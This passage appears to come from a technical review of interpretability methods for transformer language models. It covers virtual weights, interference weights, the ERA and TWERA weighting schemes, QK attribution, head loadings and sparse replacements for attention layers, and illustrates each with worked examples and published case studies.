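Here $\sigma$ is the frozen normalization denominator in front of the target. The fixed number is $V_{st}$, and from here on "virtual weight" means only this number. For a per-layer transcoder, it is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. A cross-layer feature writes several vectors before the target reads the stream, so the virtual weight adds them first:

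$$V_{st} = d_s \cdot g_t \quad \text{(per-layer)}, \qquad V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot g_t \quad \text{(cross-layer)}.$$

In the earlier worked example, the virtual weight from feature U to feature T is −2, but the sign of the edge depends on how strongly the position attends to itself. The edge is 1.25 on a prompt with a self-attention weight of 0.5, and −0.55 on one with a weight of 0.1. Each graph is correct for its own prompt, but doesn't support a general claim about what U does to T. The virtual weight doesn't either, because its sign matches the edge on only one of the two prompts.

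The residual part of an edge between different positions is zero, so the virtual weight does not contribute to the edge. Feature S has a virtual weight of 1 to T, but its edge of 4.5 comes entirely from attention.

### Reading a feature from its weights

The 2024 papers by Ge and colleagues and by Dunefsky and colleagues both studied input-independent weights alongside graphs for single prompts. One of the simplest tools from Dunefsky and colleagues is the de-embedding, which takes the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token embedding in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are those that would directly excite the feature. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, these tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames.

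The researchers tested such tools in blind case studies, trying to work out what a feature does without seeing any text that activates it. They could look at weights and at which features were active on a hidden prompt. For one feature in the ninth layer, strong contributions from the current token came from earlier features whose de-embeddings were variants of a semicolon. Contributions from previous tokens came from features for years, surnames and an opening parenthesis. The researchers guessed that the feature fires on semicolons in citations, and its top examples did include text such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)".

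The study needed the hidden prompt's activations to show which connections mattered on that prompt, and the weights to show what the features at the other end of those connections respond to.

### Virtual weights through attention heads

A connection through one attention head also has a fixed part. For head $h$, it is

$$V^{h}_{st} = g_t^{T}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, d_s.$$

On a given prompt, the source's activation, the head's attention weight, and the normalizations along the path all scale this number. In the example, the head-specific virtual weight from U to T is 9, so the whole edge is $\tfrac{1}{2}(-2 + 0.5 \times 9) = 1.25$.

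Dunefsky and colleagues used weights of this kind to study how GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. Graphs for single prompts pointed to features in MLP 10 that received their input through one head in layer 9. They then ranked the connections from MLP 0 features through that head by weight alone. The top connections came from features whose de-embeddings included two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The researchers could therefore identify the relevant inputs from the weights without a prompt, but they already knew which head to examine.

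Doing this for every head is harder because each of the many possible sequences of heads between two features has its own virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues add that these weights are useful only if one understands when and where each head attends. Kamath and colleagues compute how much each head contributes to an edge, but only for individual prompts.

A very small model avoids the problem of head sequences. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, four heads and no normalization, then calculated every virtual weight between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits. One feature fires strongly only on newlines, mostly in blocks of code declarations, yet its largest positive direct weights come from position embeddings. These weights are misleading because the same embeddings also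 reach the feature through attention, which almost exactly cancels their direct effect. Across 271 passages, the direct and attention inputs had a slope of −0.993 against each other, and their sum was nearly constant.

The direct weights that matter for this feature are negative. Newlines and other whitespace tokens receive similar input from surrounding code through attention, but the other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights, so they need much more attention input to activate the feature. Explaining the feature requires both the direct weights and the attention input.

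### Interference

Even when attention isn't involved, a large virtual weight may be meaningless. A transcoder can have millions of features, while the residual stream has at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular. Almost every pair of features therefore has a nonzero virtual weight, including pairs that are never active together. Researchers call the useless or harmful connections interference weights.

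Some of these weights can be large by chance alone. Suppose all decoder and encoder vectors were random unit vectors in a stream with 2,000 dimensions. A typical dot product would be about $1/\sqrt{2000} \approx 0.022$. But a researcher who searched 10 million features for the strongest input to one target would find a weight of around 0.12, more than five times the typical size.

Training can also produce interference in a more regular pattern. Suppose a network has to copy three features through a two-dimensional stream, and represents them as three unit vectors 120 degrees apart. Each feature has a virtual weight of 1 to its own copy, as intended, and −0.5 to each of the other two copies. The −0.5 weights aren't useful, but they exist because three vectors can't all be perpendicular to each other in two dimensions.

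In this example, a cutoff on size would separate the real weights from the interference weights. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a network to fit a more complicated circuit with 128 features into 16 dimensions. The real and interference weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The note is informal and its results are preliminary, but the researchers had seen a similar overlap in a language model.

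In Turner and colleagues' one-layer transformer, the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", but "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The weight connects a token directly to a logit, so poor transcoder features can't be the cause.

### How many large weights go unused?

Ameisen and colleagues looked for interference in their 18-layer model. They sampled 1,000 features, equally across layers, from those that were active on addition prompts and appeared in pruned graphs. They then computed all the virtual weights into and out of these features and checked about 150 million tokens of training data to see which pairs were ever active together.

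Most weights were small, and the features in the pairs with the smallest weights were very often never active together. More surprisingly, the same was true for a significant proportion of the pairs with the largest positive weights, even beyond the 99.9999th percentile. A researcher who selected the strongest connections by weight would therefore find many that had no effect on any of those tokens.

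The researchers call the result suggestive because the sample may have missed the tokens on which some connections matter. If tokens were independent draws, two features that are active together on one token in 50 million could still show no joint activation in a sample of 150 million. They would be active together about 60 times in the roughly 3 billion tokens used to train the model's largest transcoder. The test is also less informative about negative weights, since a strong inhibitor may itself keep its target from being active at the same time. The features may also be unrepresentative because they were chosen for their role in addition.

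### Weighting connections by how often they act

One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by a measure of how much the connection is used. Leaving out the denominator, the source contributes $a_s V_{st}$ to the target through the residual connection. Expected residual attribution (ERA) counts this contribution only where the target is active and averages it over all token positions in a dataset. The virtual weight is constant, so it comes out of the average:

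$$\text{ERA}_{st} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s V_{st}\big] = V_{st}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\,a_s\big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 where the target is active and 0 elsewhere. According to Ameisen and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues had also computed this quantity.

ERA treats a barely active target the same as a strongly active one, but small activations are often hard to interpret. Ameisen and colleagues therefore introduced target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which weights each position by the target's activation:

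$$\text{TWERA}_{st} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

For example, suppose feature T is active at 10 of 1,000 positions, with an activation of 4 at five of them and 1 at the other five. It has five possible sources:

| Source | Virtual weight | Where the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | Activation 2, only where T is off | 0 | 0 |
| Q | 0.5 | Activation 2, where T's activation is 4 | 0.005 | 0.8 |
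| R | 0.5 | Activation 2, where T's activation is 1 | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| G | 0.02 | Activation 50, everywhere | 0.01 | 1 |
| N | −6 | Activation 2, only where it keeps T off | 0 | 0 |

For Q, the average of $a_s a_t$ is $5 \times 2 \times 4 / 1000 = 0.04$ and the average of $a_t$ is 0.025. Their ratio is 1.6, and multiplying by the virtual weight of 0.5 gives 0.8.

Both measures remove P, which has the largest positive virtual weight but never acts on T when T is active. Ameisen and colleagues saw the same benefit with a feature that promotes names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated concepts. Ranking by TWERA filtered out many of these and kept the most interpretable connections, including one to a feature for Ultimate frisbee.

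### What the weighted measures get wrong

Source G has a tiny virtual weight but the highest TWERA. Ameisen and colleagues found many connections like this, and concluded that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation statistics and, besides removing interference, changes which connections look important. *Circuit Insights* also objects that TWERA isn't a purely weight-based method, because its statistics depend on the dataset.

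The scale of a source feature is arbitrary, so a small virtual weight is not suspicious in itself. Rescaling G to an activation of 1 would raise its virtual weight to 1 without changing its effect. Its TWERA is a correct measure of G's average contribution to T where T is active, which is 1. But G also contributes 1 everywhere else, so it can't explain why T is active at some positions and not others. Comparing a source's average contribution where the target is active with its average where the target is inactive would reveal this.

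The table also shows that these measures miss inhibition. N scores zero, the same as the irrelevant P, even though it completely determines whether T is active at some positions. Turner and colleagues handle this better by calculating how the target's activation would change without the connection, including any switch on or off. Suppose T's preactivation is −7 at a position where N contributes −12. Without N, the preactivation would be 5, so N has an effect of −5 if 5 is above T's threshold. This method takes more computation than ERA, which needs only one running average for each pair of features, because the effect has to be recalculated at every position where the source is active.

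Attention can also make ERA and TWERA differ in sign from the edges. Activations are never negative, so neither measure can have the opposite sign to the virtual weight. If every prompt in the dataset had the self-attention weight of 0.5 from the U and T example, each edge from U to T would be +1.25, but both measures would be negative.

Ameisen and colleagues compare ERA to averaging attribution graphs within a token position, without the attention part. Averaging complete edges would include attention, but the average can hide differences between prompts. The two edges from U to T, 1.25 and −0.55, average to 0.35, which describes neither prompt. Reporting how often the edge is positive, along with its average size for each sign, would preserve the difference.

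Combining edges between different positions also requires prompts whose positions correspond. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore used all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". They selected the MLP 10 features whose activations varied most across the prompts, which leaves out features that respond equally to every year.

### Does TWERA help predict what a feature does?

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner used TWERA to distinguish two features in the same model that both fired on the word "green" and promoted green-related tokens. The downstream features ranked highest by TWERA mostly concerned hexadecimal color codes for the first feature and naming colors for the second. When the model was asked for the color of grass, suppressing the second feature changed its answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the first did not change it. Suppressing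 the first did change the answer when the question was about green's hex code.

The researchers then assembled 10 groups of three to five similar features. In each group, only one feature could change the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. A score of 0 means the model always ranked the correct feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

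| Information about each feature | Average normalized rank |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it most | 0.457 |
| The same text and the tokens it promotes | 0.446 |
| The same text and its downstream features by TWERA | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Downstream features helped more than promoted tokens did, but the predictions remained poor, and 10 groups is a small sample. TWERA values, like edge weights, depend on the target's arbitrary scale, so ranking one source's connections to different targets by TWERA is meaningful only if the targets' scales are fixed.

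### Two-digit addition

Another way to reduce interference is to study only the features active on a narrow task. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept the features active on at least 10 prompts, examined the virtual weights between them, and found that most of the connections made sense.

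Studying addition reduced the number of possible connections. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features were prominent on addition, which gives about 4 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a full dictionary of 10 million features. The researchers could also plot each feature's activation at the "=" token for every pair of numbers, so they knew exactly what it did on this task. Without these plots, they made many mistakes, such as labelling a feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5.

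Some features detect one of the numbers being added, either approximately or by its last digit. The weights consistently connect these to "lookup table" features, which respond to combinations such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The lookup features in turn feed features for properties of the sum. For instance, a feature that promotes numbers ending in 5 receives input from the lookup features for 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

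Linearity explains why the intermediate step is needed. If each number contributes separately to a feature's preactivation $h$, then

$$h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4).$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active on both pairs on the left and neither pair on the right. But if both terms on the left are above the feature's threshold, at least one term on the right must be too. So features that detect single numbers can't produce a general sum feature in one step. This argument holds when attention weights and normalization denominators are the same for all four pairs.

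Interventions on the prompt "calc: 36+59=" supported this arrangement. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 weakened the features that compute the last digit but left those for the approximate size of the sum mostly intact. The model then answered 98 instead of 95. These interventions test the circuit on one prompt and leave the thousands of other connections in the global map untested.

Restricting the domain also preserves some inhibitory connections that ERA and TWERA would discard. If two features are each active on 10 addition prompts but never on the same one, a negative weight between them stays in the map.

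Few tasks are this well defined. Ameisen and colleagues had some success elsewhere, finding that a general feature for harmful requests receives input from features for specific kinds of harm, but for the most part they found global connections difficult to understand.

### How many weights matter?

If most virtual weights are interference, removing them might leave a circuit small enough to read. Turner and colleagues tested this on their one-layer model. They call a weight helpful if removing it raises the model's average loss, but measuring this for every weight was too expensive. Instead, they ranked weights by effectiveness, an estimate of how much each one changes the output probabilities. For a weight $w$ from a source with activation $s$ to a token with probability $p$, it is

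$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\,\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p(1-p)\big].$$

A large weight can be almost irrelevant because of the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a token with probability 0.5 but about 250,000 times smaller for a token with probability one in a million. The weight from "IN" to "utions" was around a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

Removing the least effective 70% of virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, from 3.38. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Choosing which weights to remove by effectiveness worked far better than removing the smallest ones. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the most effective ones were all helpful.

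Even so, the result was far too large to read as a circuit. The original model has 2.9 million parameters, but writing out every virtual weight expands it to 331 million. Keeping 30% of them leaves about 99 million. From a random sample, the researchers estimated that 2.43% of the weights, still about 8 million, could account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That estimate adds up the effects of removing weights one at a time, so removing many together could do more damage.

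Turner and colleagues doubt that a better ranking would help much. They found effectiveness quite similar to ERA-style measures, and roughly half of the sampled weights had positive average helpfulness. They suspect that the model would look sparser if described in units other than tokens and transcoder features.

Researchers can also encourage sparse connections during training. One method masks the virtual weights of a cross-layer transcoder so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. Another trains the language model itself with most of its weights set to zero. In a replication of the second method, the circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

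## Attention patterns and the missing query-key contribution

When attention patterns are frozen, an edge between two token positions shows what the attention heads moved, but not why they attended to the source position or which heads did the moving.

Suppose a head carries a source's output to a target with an attention weight of 0.9, producing an edge of 4.5, and another feature had raised that weight from 0.3. Without that feature, the edge would have been 1.5, so two thirds of the contribution depended on it. The graph has no edge for this effect, and pruning would remove the feature if it did nothing else.

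### Two prompts where the graph misses the point

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Ameisen and colleagues traced this output and found edges from "Sally" features at the first mention to the "Sally" logit and to features that promote it. These edges show that the output depends on the earlier "Sally", but the graph doesn't show why the attention heads attended to that word instead of other earlier words, such as "visiting" or "sad".

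The likely answer is an induction head, which researchers had already described in two-layer models. One head copies information about "Aunt" onto the token after it, so the position of "Sally" records that it followed "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", a later head attends to positions that followed "Aunt" and copies the name it finds there. The later head's QK circuit matches the two occurrences of "Aunt", but the graph leaves that circuit out. Older methods could expose this match, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their result might be seen as a step backward.

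In their other example, the missing step is harder to guess. They asked the model in what year World War II ended and offered (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. In the graph for the answer "B", the main source is a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", and the letter itself also has a direct path to the answer. The graph doesn't show how the model chose 1945. If the model had chosen "A" for some bad reason, the graph might well have looked the same with the letters changed.

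The researchers searched manually and found three features that seem to activate on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features mattered, but the researchers could only conjecture how they led the model to answer "B", because the influence probably ran through attention patterns.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues introduced QK attribution to explain why a head attends to a position. It works on the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax. For a query position $i$ (the position doing the attending) and a key position $j$, the score is

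$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K.$$

This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two stream vectors when the other stays fixed. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream can write each vector as a sum of feature vectors, a bias and an error:

$$x_i = \sum_m a_m v_m + b + \varepsilon_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n a'_n v_n + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

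Here $a_m$ and $a'_n$ are the feature activations at the two positions. Substituting both sums into the score and multiplying out gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_{m,n} a_m a'_n\, v_m^{T} W_{QK} v_n + \sum_m a_m\, v_m^{T} W_{QK}(b + \varepsilon_j) + \sum_n a'_n\,(b + \varepsilon_i)^{T} W_{QK} v_n + (b + \varepsilon_i)^{T} W_{QK}(b + \varepsilon_j).$$

The terms add up exactly to the score. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) derives a similar decomposition and includes the division by the square root of the head's width, which these formulas omit.

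Each term in the first sum belongs to a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Its coefficient $v_m^T W_{QK} v_n$ depends only on the trained weights, so researchers can compute it without a prompt. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) computed these coefficients for a head using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Most were small, and one pair interacted much more strongly than any other.

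In this example, a head at the second "Aunt" scores the position of "Sally", with two features on each side and no autoencoder error. On the query side, feature A ("a name comes next") has activation 2 and feature B ("the text is about an aunt") has activation 1. On the key side, feature C ("first name") has activation 3 and feature D ("name of an aunt") has activation 2. If the coefficient for A and C is 0.5, their pair contributes $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the score.

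| Query side | C, first name | D, name of an aunt | Bias | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a name comes next | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B, text about an aunt | −0.6 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| Bias | 0.6 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Column total | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |

The row totals divide the score of 7 among the query-side features, and the column totals divide it among the key-side features, so adding a row total to a column total would count some terms twice. Removing B lowers the score by 2.9 and removing D lowers it by 3, but removing both lowers it by only 2.9, because the pair's contribution of 3 disappears when either feature is removed.

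Edges in an attribution graph don't behave like this, because each source makes its own contribution to the target. A graph with one edge per source therefore has no natural place for QK attributions. Their number also grows quadratically with the number of active features, as Ameisen and colleagues had warned. With 100 active features at each position, plus a bias and an error, the score has $102^2 = 10{,}404$ terms for each head and each pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues deal with this by sorting the terms by size and reading the top of the list.

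### Scores are not patterns

How much the head attends to "Sally" depends on the scores of all the positions, because the softmax normalizes over them. If "Sally" has a score of 7 and the only other position has a score of 5, "Sally" gets a weight of 0.88. If a third position also scores 7, that weight falls to 0.47, although none of the numbers in the table have changed.

A large term can also have no effect on the attention pattern. In the example, the bias column adds 1 to the score of every key position, because the query features and the bias are the same whichever position the head is scoring. As with logits, a shift shared by all the scores cancels in the softmax, so A's interaction with the bias doesn't affect how much the head attends to "Sally" over other words.

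Comparing two key positions, $j$ and $k$, avoids both problems. The difference between their scores has a direct meaning for the pattern:

$$\log \frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik},$$

where $\alpha$ is the attention weight. Subtracting the two lists of terms therefore splits the log ratio of the weights exactly, in the same way that a logit difference splits the log odds of two tokens. The researcher still has to choose the competing position.

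Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not how those scores compete. They compute both positive and negative terms at every position, so the terms contain information about why a head did not attend to a token. But they have no automatic way to identify which suppression mattered, so they have to look for it by hand.

Chen and colleagues, whose graphs connect whole components, score an earlier component's effect on a head by the standard deviation of its contributions to the attention scores across key positions. A component that raises every score equally gets zero, as it should, because an equal shift doesn't change the softmax output. However, the standard deviation doesn't show the direction of an effect. Raising one position's score by 3 gives the same result as lowering it by 3, although the first increases attention to that position and the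 second decreases it.

### Position and normalization

Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the query and key vectors by angles that depend on their positions. The score then depends on the distance between the two positions through a rotation matrix $R$:

$$s_{ij} = x_i^{T}\, W_Q^{T}\, R_{j-i}\, W_K\, x_j.$$

The score is still bilinear for any given pair of positions, so it splits into terms as before. But each coefficient now changes with distance, so two features that raise the score when one token apart might lower it when ten tokens apart. A table for a single pair of positions can't separate the effect of distance from that of the features, because distance has no row or column.

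*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) handles this by using a separate QK matrix for every offset. It divides the model's weights, rather than its activations, into subcomponents, and each attention score becomes a sum over pairs of subcomponents. A reader can add up any set of pairs to see the attention scores they produce over the whole prompt.

Kamath and colleagues present their method for attention without rotary embeddings and expect the basic idea to extend to all the common variants. They didn't study the role of position in their examples. If a text mentions several aunts, for instance, the head should presumably favor the most recent match, but they don't explain how it would.

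If a normalization layer sits between the stream and the head, each feature vector first passes through the frozen version of that layer. With denominators of 2 at the query position and 4 at the key position, every term is an eighth as large as it would be without normalization. Any bias in the layer contributes to the bias term.

### Head loadings

QK attribution explains one head's scores, but a model has hundreds of heads or more, and most of them have nothing to do with a given edge. To find the relevant ones, Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings, which give each head's share of an edge. In their graphs of residual stream features, an edge has an attention part, an MLP part and a residual part. The loading of head $h$ is its term in the sum given earlier for the attention part:

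$$L^{h}_{s \to t} = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{T}\, W_O^{h} W_V^{h}\, v_s\right) \alpha^{h}_{ts}.$$

For example, suppose the source has activation 2, the target has activation 3, and the layer has three heads.

| Head | OV product, $v_t^T W_O W_V v_s$ | Attention weight | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.6 | −1.8 |

The attention part of the edge is 1.5. Head 1 has the largest loading, so its QK attributions are the natural place to look for the cause of the edge. Head 3 has nearly as large an effect in the opposite direction, which isn't visible in the total. Head 2 has the strongest OV connection but hardly attends to the source, so the interesting question for this head might be why its attention weight is low.

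### Why distant features are a problem

The formula for head loadings works because the two features are one layer apart. It does not apply to an edge in a transcoder graph that crosses $L$ attention layers, each with $H$ heads, because that edge combines at least $(H+1)^L$ sequences of steps, counted in the same way as the paths in the Jacobian. Cross-layer transcoders have the same problem.

Sequences of heads also make each head's share of an edge ambiguous. In the earlier case of two heads with matrices $P$ and $Q$, the frozen Jacobian was $I + P + Q + QP$. If we measured each head's share by removing it and recording how much the edge changes, both shares would include the $QP$ path, which would then be counted twice. Dividing that path between the heads would require an arbitrary rule.

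With features at every layer, a chain of features across ten layers with 12 heads each has only 120 head loadings, one per head at each step, instead of the 138 billion sequences calculated earlier. Kamath and colleagues tried three ways to add these features.

| Method | What the added features describe | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders | Information that an attention layer moves between positions | Errors build up across layers |
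| Autoencoders on attention outputs, used alongside transcoders | What an attention layer writes at each position | Errors build up across layers |
| Autoencoders on the residual stream | The contents of the stream at each layer | Effects through MLPs are no longer linear |

A multi-token transcoder replaces an attention layer. Each feature has an encoder at the source position, a decoder at the destination position, and a fixed set of weights that combine the attention patterns of the layer's heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained such transcoders with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model and found many features with clean attention patterns. One feature attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a long list of 1s.

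These transcoders use the original heads' attention patterns, so they show where information moves but not why. They also provided evidence of attention superposition, in which one behavior can be spread over several heads. When Jermyn and colleagues restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoder typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error.

A related test suggested that behaviors are also spread over layers. An autoencoder trained jointly on the value vectors of layers 4 and 10 needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same combined error. Jermyn and colleagues ask readers to treat all of these results as preliminary. If the results are correct, studying the QK circuit of one head at a time could be misleading, because each head may contribute only a fraction of several unrelated behaviors.

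Autoencoders on attention outputs are simpler to train because they need activations from only one position at a time. Jermyn and colleagues combined them with cross-layer transcoders and found the graphs moderately easier to interpret, though the improvement was smaller than they had expected. The new features often resembled ones already in the graph, and the combination of heads contributing to each feature varied from prompt to prompt.

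Kamath and colleagues adopted the residual stream autoencoders because, with the other two methods, reconstruction errors accumulated until error nodes dominated the attributions. But with these autoencoders, edges through an MLP again depend on the slopes of its neurons on that prompt, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The head loadings don't have this problem, because the attention part of an edge is linear once the pattern is frozen. The method is therefore better suited to explaining what attention did than to following a computation through many MLPs.

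### What the heads matched on

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carried the edges from "Sally" to the output. According to their QK attributions, these heads combined a search for any name with a search for the names of aunts and uncles.

Kamath and colleagues tested this on the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where those features entered the heads' QK circuits. When they removed the features there, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead.

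As with direct edges, the predicted change in the attention score is guaranteed, but the change in the model's answer is informative because the softmax and the later layers could have cancelled it. The experiment also showed some redundancy among heads. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", another head in a later layer starts to.

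They also found the earlier step that induction requires, in which information about "Aunt" reaches the position of "Sally". Nearly all the strong edges for this step used the same heads. The largest terms in their scores paired "first name" features on the query side with features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr." on the key side. Such heads are usually described as attending to the previous token. These terms suggest that they also respond to what the tokens are, although the analysis didn't measure how much position contributed.

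A variation of the prompt replaced "Aunt Sally" with "Aunt Mary Sue" and ended with "Aunt Mary". "Mary" features on the query side interacted with "token after 'Mary'" features on the key side, and "name of an aunt or uncle" features on both sides interacted with each other. The mixed pairs contributed little, like the pairs A–D and B–C in the worked example. Summarizing the score as one query concept matched with one key concept would leave out one of these two interactions. The researchers say that even describing it as two matches greatly oversimplifies what they saw.

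In another example, the model completes the French for 'the opposite of "small" is' with "grand". Suppressing "opposite" features on the query side made "grand" much less likely, and the model began to predict French synonyms of "small". Suppressing "adjective" features on the key side had a similar but weaker effect. The original graph had edges from "small" features to "large" features but couldn't show that this step depended on the word "opposite".

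### The multiple-choice question

For the World War II question, the heads behind the answer "B" responded to "correct answer" features on the key side. These features interacted with the query-side bias, which suggests that the heads tend to attend to correct answers all the time. They also interacted with query features that indicate the model should give a multiple-choice answer, which strengthened this tendency.

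Kamath and colleagues tested this explanation by suppressing the "correct answer" features on the text of option B, with and without adding them to option A or option C. They report that the experiments validated the mechanism.

This fills in the step that the original graph skipped, but it leaves open how the model marked 1945 as correct. The graph partly explains this by showing that the "correct answer" features received input from features for 1945 as the end of World War II and from features for the war's end in the question. Error nodes obscured the inputs from other positions, so the mechanism couldn't be traced further.

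### Concordance and discordance heads

The most surprising case is a question about whether the color of a banana is yellow. The model answers "Yes", and it answers "No" when "red" replaces "yellow". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model works out the color of a banana and then compares it with the color in the question.

In both versions, features at the later color word received strong input from fairly generic features at "banana", such as ones for nouns. This input activated a feature for plausible properties of things in the yellow version and a feature for discordant statements in the red version. The source features differed somewhat between versions, but not in a way that explained the different results.

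The head loadings did explain it, because different heads, called concordance heads and discordance heads, carried the edges in each version. Pairing "yellow" on the query side with "banana" on the key side raised the scores of the concordance heads and lowered those of the discordance heads. Pairing "red" with "banana" did the reverse. So the comparison takes place in the QK circuits, and the result depends on which heads then attend to "banana". An ordinary edge adds the heads together, which hides the step that distinguishes a true statement from a false one.

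In the yellow version, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" feature in the query input to these heads reduced attention from the concordance heads to "banana", increased attention from the discordance heads, and changed the answer to "No". Scaling the output of just one such head could also change the answer.

The concordance heads needed stronger steering to turn "No" into "Yes" than the discordance heads needed to turn "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest, without testing this, that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single mismatch is enough to reject it.

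The same heads seem to check arithmetic. When the model judged whether 18 + 5 = 23, features for numbers at intervals of 5 interacted with features for the operand 5. The interaction terms were positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads, and replacing 5 with 6 reversed the signs. Again, there was no clear sign that the model had calculated the sum first.

The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ provide some evidence that doesn't rely on autoencoder features. They skewed positive for the concordance heads and negative for the discordance heads. An eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue raises the score when the same direction is present at both positions, so this is roughly what one would expect from heads that test for a match or a mismatch. It is still unknown how many kinds of property the heads can check.

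These case studies show that for some questions, most of the explanation lies in the attention pattern. They cover only a few prompts, so they don't establish how often QK attribution succeeds.

### Replacing attention layers with sparse components

QK attribution still applies to the model's original heads, which may mix several behaviors. A more ambitious approach is to train a replacement for the attention layer, just as transcoders replace the MLP. Jermyn and colleagues tried this with many simple heads and found a few interpretable ones, but ran into training problems they couldn't solve.

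They also tried to explain the patterns directly by training matched pairs of query and key features. With one-dimensional features, they struggled to bring the normalized error down to about 0.25 while keeping the number of active features reasonably low. Around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what the features explained, and adding more didn't help.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, had more success with a replacement called Lorsa. It has hundreds of times as many heads as the original layer but uses only a few of them at each token. Each Lorsa head reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction, so its activation at a position is a single number:

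$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j).$$

Lorsa is trained to match the output of the original attention layer. With the pattern $A_{ij}$ frozen, a Lorsa head's activation is a sum of contributions from earlier positions, and each contribution can be split further by feature. The head can therefore be a node in an attribution graph, with incoming edges like those of a transcoder feature. Because every attention layer has such nodes, the graph no longer contains the long chains of heads.

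| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Original attention parameters | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Lorsa parameters | 18 million | 512 million |

Lorsa has far fewer QK circuits than heads because each group of 64 heads in Pythia, or 128 in Llama, shares one circuit and therefore one attention pattern. QK attribution can explain why the group attended to a position, but the heads in the group differ in what they read there. He et al. also couldn't make the QK circuits simpler than the original ones without a significant loss of performance. This fits the difficulty Jermyn et al. had with one-dimensional query and key features.

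About a quarter of the Lorsa heads corresponded to behavior that the original model spread over several heads, which is further evidence of attention superposition. In an automated test on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features. They scored significantly higher in six of 24 comparisons, lower in three and about the same in 15.

Lorsa heads can respond to specific properties of a number. For the prompt "36+62=" in Llama, three heads carried the first number to the last position. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, and only 36 meets all three conditions.

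*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) notes that a substantial fraction of Lorsa's parameters are dead, meaning they do nothing after training. The paper attributes this partly to random initialization, because attention outputs occupy only a small part of the available dimensions. Initializing each group of heads in the dimensions that the corresponding original head uses sharply reduced the number of dead parameters and improved reconstruction.

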